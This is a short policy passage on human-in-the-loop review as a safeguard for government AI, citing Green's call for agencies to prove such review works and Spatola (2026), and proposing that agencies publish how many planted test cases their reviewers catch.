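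Few governments have adopted Green's requirement that agencies show human review works before relying on it. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to new state bills. To apply Green's test, a legislator could require an agency to publish the share of planted cases its reviewers catch before the system makes its first real decision.
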